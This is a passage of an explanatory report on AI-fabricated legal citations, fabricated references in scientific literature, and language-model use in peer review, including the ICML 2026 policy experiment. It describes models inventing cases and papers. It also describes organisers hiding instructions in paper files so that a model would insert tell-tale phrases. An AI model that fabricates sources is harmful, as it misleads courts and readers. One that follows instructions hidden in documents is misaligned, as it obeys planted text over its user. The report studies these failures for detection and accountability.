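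*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but said the false citation made no difference, because the question was whether the principles in the record were right in law. The child's lawyer accepted several of those principles, and the judges considered and upheld the disputed ones. This is much better support for a conclusion with a false source than the consultants' assurances, because people outside the CPS did the checking. Rose reports no finding about how the citation got there, so the case is not evidence of AI use, and a person could have misremembered the name and date.

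AI was probably the source of two nonexistent cases cited in an earlier extradition matter. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that the CPS cited them in its written opposition to an appeal and that junior counsel repeated them in a later document. The court had both documents when it considered whether to allow the appeal to proceed, and nobody noticed the error. By repeating the cases, junior counsel added a barrister's authority to them, although nobody had found them.

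The CPS first told the court that the appellants' lawyers had discovered the error. Its own junior counsel had also failed to find the cases and had raised the matter slightly earlier, according to the Law Gazette, and the CPS apologised a second time. This internal check caught the error only after the documents had gone to court. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS conceded generative AI "may have been" the immediate source of the error but blamed the failure to verify the authorities.

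### Judges

A judge's signature has more force than a lawyer's because it turns a draft into an order that the parties must obey. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and a party who finds a false citation in an order usually has to either ask the same judge to correct it or pay for an appeal.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a woman in Georgia tried to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of the case. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted that order. American trial judges often ask the winning side to write the order, which saves time but means that a judge can sign one side's research and readers will see only the judge's conclusions.

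The wife lost a ruling that relied on two false cases. When she appealed and pointed them out, the husband's lawyer filed a brief with 15 citations, 11 of which were to cases that were invented or irrelevant to the point. One of them supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected AI because of the nature of the errors, but the lawyer had not said how they arose.

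The Mississippi case concerns a 2025 state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers' groups and others sued, and on 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law. His order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It relied on declarations by four people who were not in the court record and who, according to the federal appeals court that later reviewed the case, "may not even exist". It also quoted phrases that were not in the law and claimed, without evidence, that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of it. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) sets out the appeals court's account.

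The state's lawyers reported the errors two days later. They knew who the opposing parties were, so they easily spotted the false names. Wingate replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, which he backdated to 20 July and did not explain. When the state asked him to restore the original to the docket, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical". The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

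The corrected order still cited a nonexistent case, supposedly from another federal appeals court. The news outlet Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025. Someone had removed the incorrect parties but evidently had not looked up every authority, even though the order contained enough inventions to justify distrusting the rest.

Three months after the original order, following a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity as a "drafting assistant". He said that court staff had filed an early draft before the usual review in his chambers, and blamed "a lapse in human oversight". That explains the first order, but not why the corrected version, which he issued after the state's complaint, contained a nonexistent case.

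On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had since issued and gave the case to another judge. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The majority wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors", but it also thought that Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions, so the fabrications were only part of its reasoning. The third judge agreed only with the outcome. The court imposed no penalty on Wingate. Its ruling came fifteen months after the state first reported the errors.

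### Do sanctions work?

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison hoped that the publicity around *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later he called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025). By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), decided in August, a Florida appeal court punished a lawyer for "rampant" use of invented citations and began its explanation by noting that three years had passed since *Mata*.

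These numbers show that fines and embarrassment did not stop the practice, but sanctions may still have slowed its rise. Far more lawyers now use AI, judges know what to look for, and Charlotin began collecting cases only in 2025, all of which could have increased the number of recorded cases.

The number of cases per quarter seems to have fallen recently. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, not to the courts. Some of it may come from delays in finding decisions. Of the total of 2,334 cases, these figures leave 944 from before 2026, yet Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) put the whole database at 719 in January. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and he will probably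 find more from recent months.

Most penalties are modest. Of the 587 American entries for lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment is $3,000, and some payments include the opponent's legal fees. A few lawyers have received much heavier penalties. The payment in *Couvrette* was over $110,000, and in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) a federal appeals court suspended the lawyers from practising before it for six months.

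By a rough calculation, a typical fine adds little to a lawyer's reasons for checking citations. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 10 percent chance of containing an invented case, the court notices half the time, and the fine is then $3,000. The expected fine is 0.10 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $150. For a lawyer who charges $300 an hour, looking up 40 cases at a minute each would cost $200 in time, and reading each for ten minutes to see whether it supports the argument would cost $2,000. The threat to the lawyer's reputation and clients may well matter more, but it also depends on someone noticing.

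Courts often reduce the penalty for lawyers who admit their mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to be honest once someone has found an error, which is useful because some try to hide what happened. In a case Brinsa describes, a federal government lawyer blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and concealed that they came from AI. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly breached his duty of honesty to the court. But the prospect of a smaller penalty for admitting a mistake does little to make anyone check a brief before filing it.

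Sparing a firm because of its policies, as in Delaware, has a similar weakness. It encourages firms to write rules and train staff, but a firm can do both without finding out whether its lawyers catch errors. If the exemption depended on evidence that the firm's checks worked, such as how often its lawyers caught planted errors, firms would have a reason to test them.

Courts could also raise the chance of detecting invented cases. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit for which Hicks writes, offers software that checks every citation in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. A court clerk could run it on each new filing, and a person could check the flagged citations, some of which will be real cases missing from the collection. If this caught every invented case, the expected fine in the example would double to $300, more than the cost of looking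 the cases up. It would not have caught the corrected brief in Delaware, which cited only real cases.

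## How much fabricated material gets through scientific publishing?

Researchers can measure fabrication more easily in science than in law or consulting, because scientific papers mostly cite other papers and public databases list most existing papers. Software can look up millions of titles to check whether the cited works exist. Checking other claims, such as a sentence about what earlier studies found, requires a reader who knows the field. Counts of fabricated references therefore leave out misreported sources and false statements that cite nothing.

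### Counting references that match nothing

The largest count is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, mostly from 2020 to 2025. The papers come from the preprint servers arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities), and from a 10 percent sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

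The team first searched for the titles in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1 percent of the references. Many of the rest were not academic works, or had titles that the software had copied wrongly. A language model helped to remove the non-academic sources and clean up the titles, and a second search left 1.54 percent unmatched. The team then looked for these in Google Scholar.

A reference that matches no database record may still be genuine, because databases miss some real works. People also cited non-existent papers before chatbots could supply them. *GhostCite* describes a citation to "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" in a paper at USENIX Security 2022, a computer security conference held before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers checked the full proceedings of the conference named in the reference and found no such paper.

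Raw counts of unmatched references can mislead badly. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, could not match 17 percent of 5,514 references in AI survey papers, and concluded that nearly one citation in five "leads nowhere". By İlter's own breakdown, 78.5 percent of these were real papers whose details the software had garbled when it read the PDF files. Only 48 references, under 1 percent of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. The paper now appears under the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

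Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by comparing periods. The unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022, then rose sharply. They treated the earlier level as the normal rate of mistakes and gaps, and counted only the excess as fabricated by language models.

Suppose that 1 percent of references went unmatched before language models and 1.3 percent do now. Out of a million references, 13,000 now match nothing, and the method attributes 3,000 of them to models without identifying which ones. If a paper contains one of the 13,000, and there is no other evidence, there is a 77 percent chance that the reference is to a real work or contains an ordinary mistake. The method can therefore estimate the total number of fabricated references but can't establish that a particular paper contains one.

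The estimate also assumes that the normal rate stayed the same. If researchers had started to cite more real works that databases miss, some of the excess would be genuine citations. But Zhao and colleagues found a larger excess in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and they found the same pattern among individual papers. Language models are therefore the most likely main cause.

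### How many there are

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN. That amounted to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month, nearly two thirds of them in PubMed Central. The team estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025, assuming that the trend continued to December. This total is less exact than it looks because it includes four months of projections, but it also covers only part of the scientific literature.

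Most of the affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Authors seem to accept a few bad suggestions along with many good ones. A reader who looks up three references in such a paper will probably find that all three exist.

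Senior authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers, and small teams included fabricated references more often than large ones. Newcomers know less of the literature, and a small team has fewer people who might notice an unfamiliar title. When a fabricated reference named a real researcher, that researcher tended to be prominent, with 69 percent more publications than the people named in comparable real references. A reviewer who recognises the name has more reason to trust the fabricated reference.

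### What moderators and journals stop

ArXiv's moderators, with help from software, screen manuscripts before the site posts them. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. But the team estimates that 78.8 percent of fabricated references still passed moderation. The moderators were not auditing references. They stopped the other 21 percent or so by rejecting weak manuscripts, which contain more fabricated references.

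To test how well journals catch fabricated references, the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. The published versions still contained 85.3 percent of the preprints' fabricated references, so authors, reviewers and editors had together removed only about 15 percent. The journals' real catch rate could be higher, because the comparison includes only papers that were eventually published. Rejecting a paper stops all of its fabricated references, at least until the authors submit it elsewhere.

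Fabricated references were markedly more common in the least influential tenth of biomedical journals and markedly less common in the most influential tenth. Among the rest, the rate varied between 0.11 and 0.24 percent with no clear pattern.

Even leading journals publish some fabricated material. In July 2026 *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be traced. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that its authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed ID numbers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Deloitte's Australian team had made much the same mistake.

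### Phantom works in search engines

Some references, like the one to the Williamson paper, match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives the example of "Distraction-based attack prompts", which Google Scholar lists as a paper from the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology. The paper is not in the proceedings, yet at least two later papers cite it. The researchers who cited it may have copied the entry from Google Scholar without using AI.

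Repeated citation of an invented paper weakens the most obvious check, which is to search for its title. If nobody has cited the paper before, the search finds nothing and the reviewer has good reason to object. Once a few papers have cited it, the search may return an entry created from those citations, which isn't independent evidence that the paper exists.

The audit by Zhao and colleagues misses a fabricated reference once enough authors have repeated it. In the last stage of matching, they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. They needed a rule like this to avoid counting obscure but genuine works as fabricated.

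A reviewer could instead look in the journal's own table of contents, or follow the reference's DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's page for a work. The reviewer also has to check that the title and authors match, because the link may lead to a different paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated references and found that about a third used a valid identifier or link belonging to some other work.

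Corrections may also come too late to stop a fabricated reference from spreading. One of the 100 had already appeared in the first version of a preprint, though it was later removed. Ansari thinks a model learned the reference from that version during training, but a person could equally have copied it.

### The count in medical journals

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues (2026) judged references one by one for *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*. Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, had a personal reason to investigate. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference because he knew that models invent them. He still missed a fabricated one, which the journal's editor caught.

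Researchers screened about 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had added between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title was not in the major databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

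Both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024, but their estimates of the level differ. According to Tay, the *Lancet* team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013 percent of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27 percent in the same archive for August 2025, about 20 times as much.

Much of the gap probably comes from references that Topaz and colleagues did not check in their *Lancet* study. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods and notes that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or PubMed ID, about 97 million out of 126 million. Invented references are less likely to have either identifier. If about 1.1 percent of the unchecked references were fabricated, the two estimates would agree. Some of Zhao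 and colleagues' excess may also be real works. Running both methods on the same papers would show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

Topaz told 林 that the screening system was 91 percent accurate. The figure must refer to a sample of doubtful cases, because misjudging 9 percent of all references would have produced millions of false alarms. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods".

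Topaz also said that the study did not establish the cause, and that "paper mills", businesses that sell ready-made papers, contribute. He attributes the timing of the rise to the 100 to 200 days biomedical papers usually take from submission to publication. That delay can't fully explain the timing, because the rise came at about the same time on preprint servers, which don't wait for peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants, which generate citations automatically, became common only later.

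When the *Lancet* team looked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 percent of these papers. Many publishers may not have known of the problem, but readers of those papers still had no warning.

### The counts at AI conferences

In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues examined 4,841 papers and listed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, fewer than the "hundreds" Fortune reported. One reference gave its author as "Firstname Lastname". Ansari, who classified this list, found that 49 of the 53 papers had only one or two fabrications, while one had 13. Because he assigned each reference two categories from the start, his method guaranteed his finding that every fabrication combined two kinds of deception. He uses this finding to explain why reviewers missed the fabrications.

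*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found far more. About one in 20 NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers from 2025 had at least two references that were probably fabricated. The count also included real titles with substantially wrong authors, which software can easily misjudge. When Badalova and Mayr tried the same program on 104 references, it caught 32 of the 33 bad ones but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. Russinovich and colleagues ignored minor discrepancies and searched the web again to check suspicious cases, so their false-alarm rate was probably much lower.

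Sakai and colleagues used software to flag suspicious papers at three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) over two years, then checked the doubtful references by hand. The software flagged 2,950 of 17,842 papers, and only one in ten of those had a fabricated reference. But the number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

| Audit | Papers | Share affected | Main reason for caution |
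|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical, early 2026 | 0.36% | Skipped references without an identifier |
| *GhostCite* | AI and security, 2020–2025 | 1.07% | Mostly covers years before the rise |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% | By a company that sells the checking tool |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology, 2025 | 2.6% | Skipped references to many other venues |
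| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | About 5%, with two or more each | Includes wrong author lists |

Sakai and colleagues also found signs that peer review filters out some of these papers. Of the submissions that authors made public in the ACL 2025 review round, 30.3 percent contained at least one suspicious reference, compared with 17.7 percent of the papers published at ACL 2025. For EMNLP 2025, the shares were 24.3 and 18.8 percent. This is weak evidence that reviewers noticed the references, because most suspicious references turned out to be real, only about a sixth of submissions were public, and reviewers may have rejected the papers for other faults.

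The organisers of the 2026 conference give more direct evidence in a statement published by ACL. Reviewers identified "many non-existent references", and the organisers rejected the submissions containing them. They then ran software over the accepted papers, had experts confirm what it flagged, and found over 100 more papers that cited non-existent works. They rejected these too. The organisers don't say how many papers the reviewers had caught, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the affected papers that was. It would be about three quarters if reviewers had caught 300, but about a fifth if they had caught 25.

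### Is it the reviewers' job, and does it matter?

Defenders of peer review reply that reviewers are there to judge the research and that nobody asks them to look up references, which is a fair description of most reviewing. In ACL's February 2025 review round, reviewers had an average of 3.9 papers each, and papers at ACL's conferences have about 42 references each. At a minute per reference, a reviewer would need nearly three hours to look them all up, and the other reviewers of each paper would repeat the same searches. In one of their scans, Russinovich and colleagues used software to look up the references for about four cents a paper.

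The reply is less convincing for NeurIPS. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the conference's board as saying that "in 2025, reviewers were instructed to flag hallucinations". That is a weaker instruction than to look up every reference, but the several reviewers who approved the paper with "Firstname Lastname" in its reference list could have noticed the error by reading the list.

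The board also argued in a statement to Fortune that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Authors might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. The *PNAS* commentary fits this explanation, since its reference list started as ID numbers. In such cases the evidence may exist even though the reader can't find it. An experiment's result also seldom depends on a work that the paper's introduction mentions in passing.

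Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, want every paper with a fabricated reference retracted, partly to make authors more careful. But Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when a paper has only one or two fabricated references and they are incidental to the findings. In his study, 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two, so a correction could be enough for most of them.

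His distinction is sensible for experimental papers but much less reassuring for review articles, whose conclusions depend on the works they cite. The *Lancet* team found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which may explain the difference, but doctors and clinical guideline writers rely on reviews to learn what the evidence shows.

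In the worst cases, most of the references checked do not exist. Topaz's team found a paper on a specialised kind of surgery in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated. Retraction Watch (2026) describes an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* on mental health after bowel surgery. A librarian found that 12 of its 14 cited works did not exist. The author supplied a replacement list, which contained more non-existent works, and then a second one with real references.

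### Papers from 2026

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked papers from the main American conference on computing education. They confirmed 3 fabricated references in the 2025 papers and 17 in the 2026 papers. The 17 appeared in 2.3 percent of the 2026 papers. The researchers were careful about accusing anyone, and found that 229 of the 828 references with apparently wrong authors were correct in the printed paper and wrong only in the publisher's database.

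The number of affected papers at ACL may also have risen. The organisers found over 100 in 2026, whereas Sakai and colleagues found 32 in the 2025 main proceedings and companion volume. But Sakai and colleagues looked only for certain kinds of reference, and the conference may have accepted more papers in 2026.

The rise in fabricated references may be slowing in medicine. Tay reports 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026, only 11 percent more than in the previous quarter, after a twelvefold rise since 2023. However, the early 2026 figure covers just seven weeks, which is too short a period to establish a new trend.

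These figures mostly reflect models from before 2026, because papers take months to write, review and publish. The biomedical articles from January and February 2026, and the computing education papers, must have been written largely in 2025. None of these audits covers papers written with models from the second half of 2026. Lawyers file a brief within days of writing it, so better models would affect court records sooner. If Charlotin is right that better models explain most of the recent fall in court cases, fabricated references should become rarer in papers published in 2027. Misreported sources could become more common at the same time without affecting any of these counts.

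## What is a peer review worth when a model helped to write it?

People who evaluate scientific papers use language models, as authors do. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports that about 27 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference, showed signs of substantial model-written text. So did up to 49 percent of the statements in which senior researchers explained whether to accept a paper. The estimates are based on word frequencies, so the exact shares are uncertain.

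### From a model's opinion to a decision

At a large AI conference, about four reviewers read each paper, and each writes a report and gives a score. An *area chair*, a researcher who oversees the reviews for a batch of papers, weighs the reports and writes a *meta-review*, which summarises them and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. More senior organisers discuss the borderline cases and make the final decision.

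A model's opinion can enter peer review without the area chair noticing. A reviewer who is short of time uploads a paper and asks a model to list the paper's weaknesses. The model lists ten, and the reviewer keeps the four that seem right, rewords them and chooses a score to match. The area chair sees a qualified researcher's report and can't tell which objections came from the reviewer's own reading. If the area chair then asks a model to summarise the reports, the four objections reappear as the reviewers' shared view.

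Conferences use several reviewers because people with different knowledge notice different problems, so two reviews that draw on the same model are worth less than two separate ones. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026. Of those allowed limited use of models, 14.8 percent said they had used one to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the rules prohibited. If four such reviewers judge a paper and each decides independently whether to do this, the chance that at least two do is about 11 percent.

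Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes an experiment showing that additional reviews by models can add little. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight different models review 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the eight agreed with human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, and they missed 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

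In another part of the experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2 percent of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8 percent when they read the human ones. The comparison is biased towards the human reviews, because the conference had used them to reach its decisions.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older models as both reviewers and editors. Their editorial decisions were identical to those obtained by averaging the scores. An area chair who delegated a decision to one of these models would get a paragraph of reasoning but no judgement beyond that average.

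### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. Its organisers set two rules for how reviewers could use language models. One banned the models from every stage of reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, and did for 29 percent of papers in the main track. About half of the reviewers were willing to work under either rule.

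That left 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted limited use. The organisers put a random tenth of these (1,686) under the ban instead. Kim and colleagues found that the two groups fared almost identically.

| | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

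Reviews were about 7 percent longer where the organisers allowed limited use of a model. Area chairs also rated those reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

The organisers separately randomised reviewers who would accept either rule, assigning 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use. On the 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, average scores differed by only 0.002 points. Reviewers allowed to use models wrote about 200 (5.5 percent) more characters, and area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

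After the conference had made its decisions, 1,311 reviewers (about 7 percent of the total) answered the anonymous survey. Of those under the ban, 22.5 percent admitted using a model. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5 percent reported a use that the rule explicitly prohibited, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. Many blamed their workload or said they hadn't known which uses were allowed. The true shares may be higher, because the survey left out reviewers the organisers had caught breaking the ban, and others who broke it had a reason not to reply.

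The organisers had caught far fewer. They hid instructions in the files of papers under the ban, so that a model given the file would include two particular phrases in its output. About 1.5 percent of some 53,000 reviews under the ban contained the phrases. The organisers then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the offending reviewers. This method would miss anyone who used a model without giving it the file, or who reworded its output.

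About 84 percent of the reviewers who used a model said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully. Nobody observed them doing so, and Deloitte also said that its staff had reviewed the chatbots' work on its Australian report. About 76 percent of the reviewers said the model had saved them time. Someone who only had a model correct their English could have both saved time and checked the output carefully, since comparing a polished paragraph with the original is quick. Doing both is harder with technical checks, which 41 percent of the reviewers who were allowed limited use had asked a model to do. Although ICML holds reviewers fully responsible for the contents of their reviews, 17 percent of users did not say that they stood behind all the substantive claims in theirs.

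Area chairs had no specific guidance on models. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 47 percent had used one. Nearly half of those who described how they used it said it had helped them combine the reviewers' views.

### What a test of policies can show

The experiment randomised the rules, and many reviewers did not follow them. Let $u_B$ be the share of reviewers who use a model under the ban, $u_L$ the share who do so when the rules allow limited use, and $t$ the average change in score that use causes among reviewers whose behaviour depends on the rule. If the rule affects scores only through use, the expected difference between the two groups' average scores is

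$$(u_L - u_B)\,t$$

When the shares are close together, even a large effect of use produces only a small difference between the groups.

The comparison of reviewers' scores had a margin of error of about 0.07 points in either direction on a six-point scale. In the survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers who were allowed limited use of a model said they had used one, against 22.5 percent of those under the ban, a gap of 69 percentage points. On those figures, using a model changed scores by at most 0.07 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.1 points. But Kim and colleagues also ran 1,000 of the randomised reviewers' reports through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 52 percent of the reports written under the ban as at least partly AI-written, compared with 65 percent of the others. If the gap was only 13 percentage points, using a model could have changed scores by as much as 0.55 points,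 enough to decide many borderline papers.

Both gaps are approximate. The survey was open to all reviewers, including those who had asked for a particular rule, whereas the randomised reviewers had no preference and may have behaved more alike. Pangram makes mistakes, and it can't detect when a reviewer used a model to understand a paper but wrote the review alone. The true limit probably lies between the two figures.

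Full compliance would have given a sharper estimate of the effect of using a model for help with reading and wording. It still wouldn't have measured the effect of letting a model judge the paper, because both rules prohibited that. Some reviewers did it anyway, but those who would have done so under either rule add nothing to the comparison, since the rule didn't change what they did.

Equal averages could also hide changes that cancel out. If models led reviewers to miss errors in some papers and raise false objections to others, the conference might accept the same number of papers but different ones. The experiment measured quality by the area chairs' opinion and did not check whether the reviews were correct. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. At ICML, adjusting for length halved the quality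 advantage of reviews written under limited use.

The results are more informative about the decision ICML's organisers faced. A conference that switches from banning models to allowing limited use, with similar enforcement, can expect its average scores and acceptance rate to stay about the same.

### Why AI-assisted reviews have higher scores

*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Latona and colleagues, which found that at least 15.8 percent of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. These reviews tended to give higher scores, and the papers that received them were more likely to be accepted.

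Those reviewers chose for themselves whether to use a model, so the difference may be due to *confounding*, where another factor, such as the paper's subject or the reviewer's experience, influences both that choice and the score.

Sharma and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 were more generous than other reviews, but found no clear evidence that they favoured AI-assisted papers. On a scale from 1 to 10, scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.25 points higher for ordinary papers and 0.63 points higher for AI-assisted papers. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak, which could produce this 0.38-point gap without any favouritism. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review, the gap shrank to 0.10 points and could have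 been due to chance. AI-assisted reviews still scored ordinary papers 0.24 points higher.

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. A hurried or inexperienced reviewer may be both more likely to use a model and less willing to recommend rejection, and might have given the same score without the model. Wu and colleagues found that reviews became longer and more fluent after language models appeared, especially those by reviewers with low confidence in their assessment. AI-assisted reviews also contained more summary of the paper and less discussion of its originality.

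Random assignment accounts for differences between reviewers, so the ICML experiment can test whether models cause the leniency. The 0.25-point difference at ICLR equals about 0.14 points on ICML's shorter scale. If models caused that whole difference, and the survey's 69-percentage-point gap in use is right, reviewers allowed limited use should have scored papers about 0.10 points higher, which is just outside the margin of error. If Pangram's 13-percentage-point gap is right, the expected difference is only about 0.02 points, far too small for the experiment to detect. The ICML results therefore count against a causal effect of this size only if the survey is closer to the truth than the detector.

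Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of how human reviewers rated the paper. The AI-assisted reviews at the conference distinguished better between strong and weak papers, so most reviewers can't simply have copied a model's score. GPT-4o is now old, but newer models have other weaknesses. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote papers in more and less confident language and found that model-written reviews favored the confident wording regardless of the scientific content.

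For meta-reviews, the association with acceptance is harder to interpret. Among ICLR papers with similar scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24 percent higher if the meta-review was AI-assisted. That would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 50 percent to 55 percent. But an area chair who has already decided may be more willing to let a model write up an acceptance than a rejection, because disappointed authors will read a rejection closely. The area chairs were probably not just following the model's recommendations. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting 19 percent of them, while the conference had accepted 47 percent.

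### Could a model's reviews be better?

If models review papers better than people do, a reviewer who relies on one may be helping authors and readers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest case that models do review better. It uses 134 expert reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service Harvard developed to give academics comments on drafts before journal submission. The service chooses its reviewers carefully and pays them well, and 88 percent of the authors who answered a survey rated their review as high or very high quality.

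In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, Dolan (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews without knowing which was which, and former journal editors did the same for a sample. The AI reviews scored much better on every measure. They contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Both GPT-5.5 and the editors preferred them in the large majority of cases.

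Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one model may favour another's way of thinking. King and Worthington had anticipated part of this objection, so they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the preference. The editors also agreed with the AI judge, which makes bias in the judge a less likely explanation. Li replies that the editors had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would, so they could not judge the scientific depth of the comments. This is a fair criticism of the editors' preferences, but it doesn't explain why the rate of incorrect claims was about three times as high in the human reviews.

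Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another study, two editors of a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Li cites a study in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness.

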